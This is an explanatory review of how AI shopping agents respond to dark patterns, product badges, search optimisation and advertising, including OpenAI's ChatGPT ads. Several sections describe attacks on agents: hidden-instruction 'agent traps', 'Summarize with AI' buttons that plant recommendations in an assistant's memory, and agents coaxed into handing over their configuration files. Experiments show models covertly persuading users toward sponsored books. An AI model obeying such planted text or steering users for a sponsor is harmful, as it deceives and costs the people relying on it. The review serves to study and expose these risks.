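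The same distinction would explain why the economists' lotteries could give such different results. In a lottery, all the relevant facts are on the screen, so a capable model can work out the answer and doesn't need a badge. In an ordinary shop the relevant facts are missing, and the agent has to rely on whatever the seller provides. That may also be why ratings kept working in Sabbah and Acar's test, since a rating is at least supposed to indicate quality.

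Preselection can also take two forms. In the lottery experiment, the agent's only task is to choose between two options, so it will look at both even if one is already selected. On a shop page, the preselected option may be a ticked box that adds an extra item while the agent's task is about something else. To avoid paying for the item, the agent has to notice the box, realise that the user wouldn't want the item, and take an extra step to remove it.

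The experiments also use different definitions of falling for a pattern. In one DECEPTICON task, two air fryers cost $882.90 each, but one was advertised as reduced from $1,669.99. The agent chose the "reduced" one and so failed the test. The user would have paid the same for either, and nothing in the agent's reasoning suggests that the other air fryer was better. A pre-selected $99 subscription does far more harm than this, but each counts as one failure.

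SusBench's hidden-information score has a similar weakness. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues recorded a failure whenever the agent did not click a line such as "See extra fee of the product". This measures whether the agent looked, but an agent that doesn't look may still end up with the right product at an acceptable price. The 85 to 92 per cent in the table is therefore a poor estimate of how often users would lose money.

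TrickyArena and SusBench also differ in how they treat runs that go wrong for reasons other than the dark pattern. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts to buy a phone whose checkout adds insurance. It gets stuck before the checkout 40 times, buys the insurance 30 times and removes it 30 times. TrickyArena would count the 40 stuck runs as evasions and report a susceptibility rate of 30 per cent. SusBench leaves out runs in which the agent never responds to the pattern, so it would report 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent.

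The age of the models matters mainly when we compare these three benchmarks with Manic's test. TrickyArena used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the newest models in the other two date from 2025. The benchmarks' exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about the agents people use at the end of 2026.

### Does capability make agents easier to fool?

Cuvin and colleagues concluded from DECEPTICON that more capable models are more vulnerable. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models trained on the same data. Susceptibility rose from 43.8 per cent for the smallest, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to 73.7 per cent for the largest, with 72 billion.

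They also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was more susceptible when it was allowed to reason more before acting. Its susceptibility was 38.5 per cent with a limit of 256 tokens, 57.7 per cent with 2,048 and 71.2 per cent with 16,384.

Their explanation is that longer reasoning gives the seller's message more chances to have an effect. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it was gone forever. With a limit of 256 tokens, Gemini dismissed this as "classic marketing" and bought a different one. With the highest limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it, reasoned that "it could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought Air Fryer B.

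Training models to follow instructions closely may add to the problem, because they may then obey an official-looking instruction on a web page that most people would ignore. This could help explain why agents did so badly against obstruction, where the page puts extra steps in their way.

A more mundane explanation is that weak agents don't get far enough to be fooled. For example, an agent that never reaches the checkout can't be tricked into buying unwanted insurance there. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs in which the three weakest agents had failed the task and escaped the pattern. In most of them, the agent got stuck in a loop or gave up before the pattern could take effect, and it deliberately avoided the pattern in only a few.

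DECEPTICON's results suggest that this explains much of the rise with model size. The smallest Qwen model finished 11.7 per cent of its tasks and was steered in 43.8 per cent of runs. These groups may overlap, so at least 44.5 per cent of runs ended with neither result. Among the remaining runs, the model was steered in at least 79 per cent (43.8 out of 55.5). The same calculation for the largest model gives between 74 and 100 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with no increase among runs in which the model either finished the task or was steered.

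Longer reasoning did seem to make Gemini worse. Between 256 and 2,048 tokens, it fell for more patterns but also finished more tasks, so the rise in susceptibility could be because it got further. That is harder to argue between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, where the share of tasks it finished fell from 38.5 to 26.9 per cent while susceptibility kept rising. Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to high increased its susceptibility only from 67.2 to 70.2 per cent, which is close to the margin of error.

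TrickyArena also has a result that incompetence doesn't fully explain. Browser Use was deceived in 77 per cent of the tasks it finished, but Agent-E in only 28 per cent. Agent-E finished far fewer tasks, and perhaps the ones it could manage had dark patterns that were easy to avoid. Or, as Ersoy and colleagues suggest, effective agents may accept whatever is in their way in order to finish the task. If so, the difference would come from how developers built the agents rather than from the model's intelligence, since both agents ran GPT-4o.

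In comparisons between models, susceptibility doesn't rise steadily with capability. In DECEPTICON, GPT-5 was steered less often than the older GPT-4o, and the agent that finished the most tasks, Browser Use with o3, was the least susceptible of the six. When Ersoy and colleagues ran three agents on different models, all three models finished between 65 and 69 per cent of tasks on sites without dark patterns, but their susceptibility ranged from 51 per cent for GPT-4o to 66 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

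In a later result reported in an appendix to DECEPTICON, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both more capable and less susceptible than an earlier one using Claude Sonnet 4. The newer agent ran on Anthropic's own software for controlling a computer, finished 61.7 per cent of tasks and was steered in 51.7 per cent of runs. The earlier one ran on the Magnitude software, finished 20.8 per cent of tasks and was steered in 68.3 per cent of runs. The comparison is rough, because the software changed along with the model and the percentages suggest a sample of only about 60 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also resisted nearly all manipulation in Microsoft's simulated marketplace.

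*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, from September 2026, may reconcile some of these findings. Agents set to reason at length became much less susceptible to preset defaults but more susceptible to social influence. Reasoning may help an agent notice a ticked box, but also give it time to build an argument from what other people supposedly chose.

If so, no single rule links capability to susceptibility. More reasoning could raise or lower a model's average susceptibility across many patterns, depending on how many are boxes to untick and how many are claims to weigh. Claude Opus's perfect record in Manic's test is also evidence against the idea that stronger models are necessarily easier to fool. A model may still reason its way into trusting a seller's claim, but nobody has rerun the three benchmarks on the leading models of late 2026 to see how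 common that still is.

### Warnings and guard models

The simplest remedy is to warn the agent. Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the standing instructions of their four simple agents and told the agents not to be influenced. Average susceptibility fell from about 75 to 63 per cent. The warning helped most against urgency and social proof, which are easy to spot once described.

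A guard model is a second AI model that examines the page and reports any dark pattern to the agent. The researchers simulated a guard with perfect detection by always giving the agent the right warning for the pattern on the page. Average susceptibility fell to 46 per cent, and the share of tasks finished rose from 23 to 58 per cent. When they tested detection separately, the models detected the pattern at least once in 63 to 73 per cent of tasks and were correct in only 32 to 71 per cent of individual steps, so a working system would probably protect agents less well.

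Some of the warnings were also crude. Those for urgency and social proof were instructions to choose any item without the pattern. That rule works on a test site where every such claim is a trick, but on a real site it would make the agent avoid a product that really is popular, or skip the last two seats on the only convenient flight.

Even agents that had been correctly warned often recognised the trick and fell for it anyway. One agent, looking for a vinyl cutter, described a "HOT DEAL" pop-up as a classic pressure tactic. It then decided that the machine looked suitable and might save money, and pressed the button to add it to the cart. Another, buying a headset stand, had been warned about unrequested items in the cart. It noticed extra packaging there and a higher total than expected, but still went on to the checkout.

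Ersoy and colleagues got a similar result when they named the exact pattern on the page and explained how to avoid it. In the two situations they tried, susceptibility dropped by about 32 per cent but was still 43 per cent. In DECEPTICON, the best-protected agent, GPT-5 with a perfect guard, still fell for 39 per cent of the patterns, while people with no warning fell for 31 per cent. The agents in Ersoy's study worked alone, whereas Jingyu Tang and colleagues, in a study cited in *Visual Authority Drift* (2026), looked at human oversight.

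## How do sellers compete to be chosen by agents?

Designers made countdown timers and pre-ticked boxes for people, but agents encounter them too. Sellers can also target agents deliberately by paying for a better position, rewording a product description, or writing pages that AI systems are likely to quote. Some go further and hide instructions for the agent, or try to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. These tactics range from clearer product descriptions, which few people would oppose, to hidden instructions, which few would defend, and many fall in between.

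### Position and badges

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out what influences an agent's choice. The results page shows eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings from eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. The agent gets a screenshot and a general instruction to buy something suitable for a typical person, then puts one product in the cart.

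The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and gave random products a "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or low-stock tag. Because the tags were assigned at random, better products were no more likely to have one, so any effect must come from the tag itself.

They then fitted a standard model of choice. Each product j gets a score U, to which every feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the agent chooses it with probability

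P(j) = e^U(j) / [e^U(1) + … + e^U(8)]

Adding b to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^b. With Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. The tag would raise a product's chance from 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24 per cent (odds of 2.9 to 9).

The table shows how often, in per cent, each model would choose a product that it would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time. The last two rows follow from the fitted scores.

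| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| Bottom row to top row | 27 | 24 | 14 |
| Top row with "Sponsored" tag | 25 | 20 | 11 |

The agents were less likely to choose products labeled as ads and much more likely to choose products the shop itself endorsed. An ad can still help the seller, because it buys a better position along with the label. With Claude Sonnet 4, the benefit of moving to the top row far outweighed the harm from the label, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the label cancelled most of the gain.

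The best position also differed between models, so a shop can't sell one "top spot" that works on every agent. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right half of the page. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 per cent of the time, and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often.

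Such a position may lose its value when the model is updated. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped. The bias also persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so the page's visual layout can't be the only cause.

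Newer models have replaced all three, but in a later poster with the same title, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report effects in the same directions for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Sponsored tags still lowered a product's chances of being chosen, endorsements still raised them, and the best position still depended on the model.

### What a sentence is worth

Allouah and colleagues also let a seller respond. They ran 200 trials to measure each product's market share and picked one product at random. They showed an AI model the page and the rivals' shares and asked it to improve that product's description, but forbade it to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the 200 trials with the new description.

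After the seller rewrote its description, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product category and buyer model, but in the rest the effect was large, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini as the buyer. Only one seller rewrote its description in each test, so the gains might shrink if rivals did the same.

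*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the monetary value of individual sentences in product descriptions. The researchers show an agent two closely matched products and add a sentence to the description of one. They then raise that product's price until the agent chooses it only half the time. The price increase is the value of the sentence.

When GPT-4o chose headphones, the claim "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9 per cent of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8 per cent, but the same sentence on a coffee machine was worth only 1.9 per cent. "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6 per cent, yet at equal prices GPT-4o chose the supposedly scarce product 95 per cent of the time. A test that only counted choices would therefore have made scarcity look almost as powerful as the best-seller claim.

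Some models would pay more for a product when its description stated the same fact more favourably. GPT-4o would pay 22.3 per cent more for a product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for one described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Claude Sonnet would pay 7.6 per cent more, although it would pay less than 2 per cent more for the expert recommendation and the 10,000 customers. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, would pay nothing extra.

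These are rough values for ageing models. The test used six pairs of headphones, and rewording the agent's task moved some values by about eight points. A large value also doesn't prove the agent made a mistake. If 10,000 people really bought the headphones, that is some evidence they are good.

### Does writing for AI search engines work?

Good wording helps a seller only if the agent finds the page. Generative engine optimization is the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will retrieve, cite or recommend them. It adapts the older practice of search engine optimization, which helps pages rank well on Google.

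Being cited in AI summaries matters more now that fewer people click on search results, because many readers will see nothing about a company beyond the summary. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) quotes an analysis of 68,879 Google searches. It found that only 1 per cent of users who saw an AI summary clicked on a source it cited, while 15 per cent clicked on an ordinary result when there was no summary.

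Consultants often promise gains of "up to 40%", a figure from the 2024 paper that gave the field its name. As Martinez (2026) explains in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, the paper's researchers gave GPT-3.5 five web pages and asked it to write an answer, then added quotations to one page and tried again. That page's share of the answer, with earlier passages counting for more, rose from 19.3 to 27.2 per cent, a relative gain of 41 per cent. The experiment didn't test whether a search engine would find the page or whether more people would visit it.

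The shares of the five pages always add up to 100 per cent, so a page can gain share only if at least one other page loses it. Adding references more than doubled the share of the page in fifth place, but the page in first place lost 30 per cent of its share when it used the same technique. In a later test called C-SEO Bench, only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and subject area brought a significant improvement, and gains shrank as more competitors used the same technique.

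A page has to pass several stages before a reader sees it cited:

P(cited) = P(AI searches) × P(page retrieved, if AI searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved)

Rewriting a page can make an AI system more likely to cite it once retrieved, but less likely to retrieve it in the first place. If a system retrieves a page for 20 per cent of questions and cites it in half of those cases, the page appears in 10 per cent of answers. A rewrite that raises the citation rate to 55 per cent but lowers the retrieval rate to 17 per cent would reduce that share to 9.4 per cent. SAGEO Arena, a test that included the search stage, found that rewriting the main text of pages reduced their presence among the top 20 results by about 9 per cent and their final citations by 6 per cent.

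In the largest recent study, *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 706 commercial questions to three real AI search systems, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, over 90 days. They collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most questions were about home internet in the United States, and the rest were about specialist software for architects and engineers.

Chen and Koudas tested the features that consultants most often recommend, such as lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) and summary boxes. In the home internet data, pages with an FAQ list had 18 per cent more citations than pages without one. But popular websites use FAQ lists more often, and AI systems cite those sites more for other reasons. The advantage disappeared in comparisons between pages of the same website. The same happened with summary boxes, named authors, faster pages and structured data, which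 is a standard way of labelling a page's contents for software.

The advice to write about what people ask did hold up. Among pages of the same site, those with a paragraph that matched a question one standard deviation better than usual had 15.5 per cent more citations, and those with a better-matching title had 14.1 per cent more. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the fact that the systems search largely by meaning.

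Even so, all the measured features of a page together explained only 2.8 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, while ChatGPT's own search results explained 32 per cent. ChatGPT cited 44 per cent of the pages that its search ranked first, and 3.5 per cent of those ranked 11th to 20th. Retrieval naturally predicts citation well, since ChatGPT only cited pages it had retrieved, and publishers can't learn from the 32 per cent figure how to get retrieved. Ranking well on Google doesn't solve that problem, because 97 per cent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches. ChatGPT also rewrote its searches every time, and two runs on the same day had only 15 per cent of their cited pages in common.

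Well-known brands have an advantage that sellers cannot gain by editing their pages. Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT product profiles with randomly assigned brand names, and told it that the names meant nothing. The same profile reached the top three in 80 per cent of answers under one name and 39 per cent under another. A famous name can also hurt. Spectrum, a cable company, lost 33 points in a ranking of internet providers once the model was given its name. Small software vendors, about which the model had little information, depended on independent websites. The odds that an answer mentioned a vendor were about 40 times higher if it cited an independent page that named the vendor.

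The study used the small models GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite through their APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently. There is even less evidence that optimisation brings customers. Martinez describes one website where visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold across the whole site, but visits to the unoptimised pages also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT itself was growing.

### Ads that agents can read

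Display ads rely on pictures, but many agents work mainly from a page's code. For *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) copied the website of an Austrian newspaper, the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, and filled it with banners, videos, coupons and subscription offers. They gave ten tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all running in Browser Use, and repeated each task ten times per model, for a total of 300 runs. They then tested particular ad formats. They also tried OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works from screenshots.

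In 30 runs, the three Browser Use agents never clicked a banner that was only an image with "Order Now" drawn into it. When the researchers put a real button over the image, the agents clicked a banner in 19 of 30 runs. With a text description that people couldn't see but software could read, they clicked one in 29 of 30. When identical banners with real buttons stood on both sides of the page, the agents clicked only the left one. Operator ignored the banners and used the "Subscribe" link at the top of the page.

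The agents also stopped scrolling early. The researchers hid a discount code on the tenth page of an endlessly scrolling feed and asked the agents for it by name. No agent got that far, and runs averaged between 0.7 and 2.5 scrolls. Another code appeared for two seconds in a 12-second video. GPT-4o caught it once in ten attempts, because it happened to be on the page at the right moment. Endless feeds and video, which hold people's attention well, were poor ways to reach these agents.

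But a plain text offer could be very effective. One task was to find any prize draw on the site and enter it. The draw offered a trip for two to Jesolo, Italy, but entering required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each bought the subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash bought it in seven.

The researchers were partly responsible for this, since they had told the agents to enter the prize draws and given them made-up card details. The agents didn't buy a subscription when it would only have made an article easier to read. Advertisers could still conclude that an agent may spend money if a purchase looks necessary for its task. Operator refused to enter any prize draws and asked the user before any purchase. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study.

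Most of the changes that made ads visible to agents also make those ads accessible to blind people, whose screen readers depend on text and properly labelled buttons too. Nitu and colleagues cite research showing that more than half of banner ads lack a meaningful text description, so advertisers who add one for agents would also help blind people.

### Recommendations planted in memory

Many assistants now remember facts about their users between conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers described how companies try to get themselves into that memory, a practice the researchers call AI recommendation poisoning.

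A company can put a "Summarize with AI" button on its website that opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, the assistant may favour that company weeks later, when the user asks about something else and has forgotten the button. The request appears to come from the user, so the assistant has less reason to distrust it than if it had read the same instruction on a web page.

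Over 60 days, the researchers found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the requests came from real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one of the businesses sold security products. Besides claiming that the company was trustworthy, some requests tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising copy. Ready-made tools, marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", were freely available, so the companies didn't need much technical skill.

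Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that is installed on a person's computer without clear consent and keeps showing ads. But its researchers counted attempts rather than successes. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. They looked only at links in email traffic, so their count is weak evidence of how common such buttons are on the web.

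### Traps for agents

Recommendation poisoning is one of many ways to manipulate an agent through what it reads. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *AI Agent Traps* (2026), sort these into six classes according to the part of the system they target:

- Content injection traps target perception. They hide instructions in parts of a page that the agent reads but people don't see.
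- Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning. They contain no instructions, only slanted or authoritative-sounding text that tilts the agent's conclusions.
- Cognitive state traps target memory and learning, for example by planting false statements in documents that the agent will consult later. Recommendation poisoning fits here.
- Behavioural control traps target actions. They give the agent explicit commands, such as to send private data to the attacker.
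- Systemic traps target many agents at once, for instance with a signal that sends them all after the same limited resource.
- Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to mislead the person who supervises it.

Sellers have an obvious use for some of these traps, and Franklin and colleagues list "surreptitious product endorsements" among the likely motives. They cite a test on 280 web pages in which hidden instructions changed the AI's summary in 15 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In another, simple planted instructions partly diverted agents in up to 86 per cent of scenarios, though attackers achieved their full goal much less often.

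The paper calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes more theoretical. Franklin made a stronger claim on social media, writing that every type has "documented proof-of-concept attacks", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. But a laboratory demonstration doesn't show that anyone uses the trap in real shops.

Martinez considers a 2025 study by Nestaas and colleagues the strongest published evidence of manipulation across several commercial systems. In that study, text written to manipulate the AI raised the recommendation rate of an invented camera from 34 to 59 per cent. Seip and Hein (2026) showed in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* that altered product images can also redirect the choice of an agent that relies on vision.

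Sellers as a group may not benefit from these attacks. According to *A Cue's Hidden Price*, the study of the invented camera also found that recommendation rates fell for all products as more sellers used them. Each seller still has a reason to attack whatever the others do, so the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

### Where does marketing end?

Martinez proposes four tests for an acceptable edit. The facts and their qualifications must remain true. Any statistics, reviews and references must be genuine. The page must inform its readers and contain no hidden commands to the model. The seller must disclose its commercial intent and not invent faults in competitors. The planted memories fail the third test because the button hides a command. *A Cue's Hidden Price* uses truthfulness as a simpler standard.

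Both standards allow "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" if it is true, although GPT-4o would pay 22 per cent more for a product described that way than for one described by its returns. Franklin and colleagues draw the boundary elsewhere, and one of their examples of semantic manipulation is a seller who calls a product "the industry-standard solution" to sway an AI's summary. Many ordinary company websites use similar phrases. Martinez's tests mostly concern what a page contains, while the DeepMind definition depends on whether someone designed the text to misdirect an agent. That intent is as hard to observe as it is with dark patterns.

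Hidden text is also hard to regulate. Blind readers need accurate invisible labels, such as one that identifies a banner as a link to a subscription page, but an attacker can use hidden text to tell an agent which product to recommend. A ban on hidden text would therefore harm accessibility, so any workable rule has to depend on the text's content.

Some advertisers doubt that there is a line between advertising and prompt injection. In *How to Win Friends and Influence Non-People*, Liss writes that "Advertising is like prompt injection attacks on humans". Liss used an AI agent to promote an invented product on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Dozens of agents praised it, but most did nothing more. Liss then presented the offer as a test of whether they had real agency, and some handed over the files that define their personalities. This is one advertiser's anecdote. Liss says the best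 place to learn how to advertise to AI is the community of people who try to break its safeguards.

How strictly a filter treats promotion also affects honest sellers. Martinez warns that an overly strict filter could penalise small publishers for describing their own products. A lax filter would favour whoever can produce the most text.

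## How can an assistant steer its user for an advertiser?

A seller who can't influence an assistant directly can pay the company that runs it. That company can show an ad next to the assistant's answer, or have the assistant favour the advertiser within the answer. OpenAI sells ads next to ChatGPT's answers and promises that they don't influence the answers. Researchers have mostly studied influence within the answer, by instructing a model to promote something and recording what the model or its users do. These experiments don't show whether any company gives its assistant such instructions.

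### Ads below ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see ads, and users on other plans don't. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The ad appears below the answer and is labeled as sponsored. In OpenAI's illustration, a grocer's ad for an enchilada kit appears below tips for planning a potluck.

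OpenAI said it would show no ads during the test to users it believed to be under 18, and none near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad, but don't receive anyone's chats or personal details. Users can dismiss an ad, delete their ad data and switch off personalisation.

OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that the company was aiming for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. By the end of August, tens of thousands of advertisers were using the platform and revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI has turned to two outside ad-technology firms to fill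 the space these advertisers leave unused.

The 2030 goal would require a hundred times the August revenue. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, so the August rate comes to about 83 cents per person per year. Even with an audience of four billion, OpenAI would have to earn $25 a year from each person, about 30 times as much. It could do that by showing more ads or making each ad more effective.

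In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, the blogger Battelle (2026) called the first ads "harmless enough" and compared them to the early ads on Google and Facebook. Battelle expected them to become far more sophisticated, and noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to introduce "additional formats, objectives and buying models".

OpenAI has changed its ad formats. At launch, its list of places without ads included the moment after ChatGPT generates an image, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. On October 5, OpenAI announced visual ads with product pictures, and illustrated them with ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. This breaks no promise, because the list described only the test, but users can't rely on the original limits. By contrast, OpenAI says the independence of answers from ads "will always remain true".

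### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

A search engine can match ads to the words someone types, but in a conversation the useful details may be spread over many messages. A user might mention a daughter's birthday and later a nut allergy, and a bakery would want to know both. OpenAI therefore has a language model interpret what the user wants across several turns (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). If personalisation is on, the system also uses past chats and earlier responses to ads.

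EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the main parts of the system:

- Search software turns the conversation into queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and uses them to find ads that might fit.
- A language model trained for the task reads the chat and nominates candidates.
- Filters check each candidate's relevance and eligibility, apply the advertiser's budget and OpenAI's policies, and remove duplicates.
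- An auction, not the language model, decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
- A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes the ad auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In such an auction, the system usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the ad with the highest score wins, and the winning advertiser pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

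Suppose a user is planning a week of dinners. A meal-kit company bids $3 per click and has a relevance score of 0.8, while a credit card company bids $5 and has a score of 0.4. The meal kit wins with 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 against 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, and pays 2.0 / 0.8 = $2.50 per click. The scores are invented, but the bids are within the $3 to $5 range that OpenAI recommends advertisers start with.

Weighting ads by relevance makes it expensive to buy a place in an unrelated conversation, but it doesn't ensure that a relevant ad is good for the user. For example, a high-interest loan is very relevant to someone who has just written that they can't pay the rent.

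Advertisers can't see the queries that OpenAI's system writes about a conversation, and OpenAI has no plans to report results for individual prompts, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. This protects users' privacy, but it also means advertisers can't tell what the system inferred a user wanted when it chose their ad.

### Sponsored Agents

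On September 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user talk to an agent that a business has paid for. According to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, a user who clicks an ad can start a labelled conversation with the business's agent, explain what matters to them, ask questions and follow a link to the business's website. OpenAI keeps this conversation separate from the user's ChatGPT conversation. A small group of advertisers in the United States took part in the first test.

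A Sponsored Agent is much like a salesperson in a brand's own shop. The customer knows who pays the salesperson and can leave, but the salesperson can tailor the pitch to whatever the customer reveals, which a banner ad can't do.

That ability has commercial appeal. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT* reports that Smartly, an advertising technology firm that works with OpenAI, offers a similar chat format on Meta's platforms and says it brings five times the sales of Meta's basic ads. The figure is Smartly's own, and people who choose to chat with a shop were probably already closer to buying. The difference may come as much from who opens the chat as from what the agent tells them.

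### Can outsiders check that answers are independent?

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI runs the ad services, models and code separately from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers, and a failure on the ad side doesn't delay the answer. If the system never waits for the ad auction before answering, the answer can't depend on which advertiser wins. That would rule out the most direct form of influence, in which the model is given the winner's name and works it into the answer.

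In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights raises the possibility that a company could build an advertiser's influence into a model during training. Users can't see the data and methods OpenAI uses to train its models, so they can't tell whether it has adjusted answers to favour a product. A company could train a model on examples that praise a partner's products even if its ad system ran on entirely separate computers. The centre also doubts that advertisers will settle for a labelled box when ChatGPT's appeal lies in its personal conversation. It argues that a company could influence answers this way and might want to, but offers no evidence that OpenAI has done so.

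OpenAI's case rests on its stated principles, its description of the separate systems and its own measurements. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. That suggests people don't mind the ads, but it doesn't show that the answers are independent of them, because people are poor at noticing when an assistant steers them. In an experiment described in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), fewer than one in four users reported any bias in a chatbot that was actively promoting certain books.

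Outsiders can study the ads that people see. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) draws on a large-scale analysis of who sees them. It is harder to audit answers for advertisers' influence. A researcher could put the same thousand shopping questions to accounts on plans with and without ads, then count how often each set of answers names an advertiser. A gap would be suspicious, but the plans might use different models or settings. Finding no gap wouldn't rule out steering, since a change in training could affect every plan equally.

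A conclusive audit would need the company's cooperation, since Salvi and colleagues note that an outside auditor lacks access to the system's objectives, constraints and logs. The promise of independence is plausible and consistent with the system OpenAI describes, but without this information users have to take it on trust.

### When a model has a reason to favour a sponsor

A company could influence answers without retraining the model. In the flight-booking test from *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, a system prompt that only encouraged the models to favour the sponsors made most of them recommend the more expensive flight.

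That test measured recommendations rather than purchases. A real traveller might see the $1,400 fare and look elsewhere. To find out how people respond, Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the United States. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles priced from $3 to $10, and expected to receive it after the study.

The software randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average. A person who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

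Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The first was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The other four were chats, in which a model searched the catalogue and showed the books in a swipeable row. Each chat participant talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. In one chat version, the sponsored books came first but the model described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to take the sponsored books.

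The table shows results in per cent. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2 | 17.9 |
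| Chat, model persuades, with label and warning | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chat, model persuades and hides it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

Replacing search with chat made no statistically significant difference, but instructing the model to persuade did, adding 34 percentage points to the neutral chat's result. All five models had similar effects, so the finding doesn't depend on one company's product.

Only 22.3 per cent of participants in the plain persuasion version reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the model was promoting, with an average score of 80 per cent. When the researchers told the model to be subtle, 14.6 per cent reported bias, though the model also became less persuasive. A company that hid its steering this way would therefore lose some sales but still sell far more sponsored books than with placement alone.

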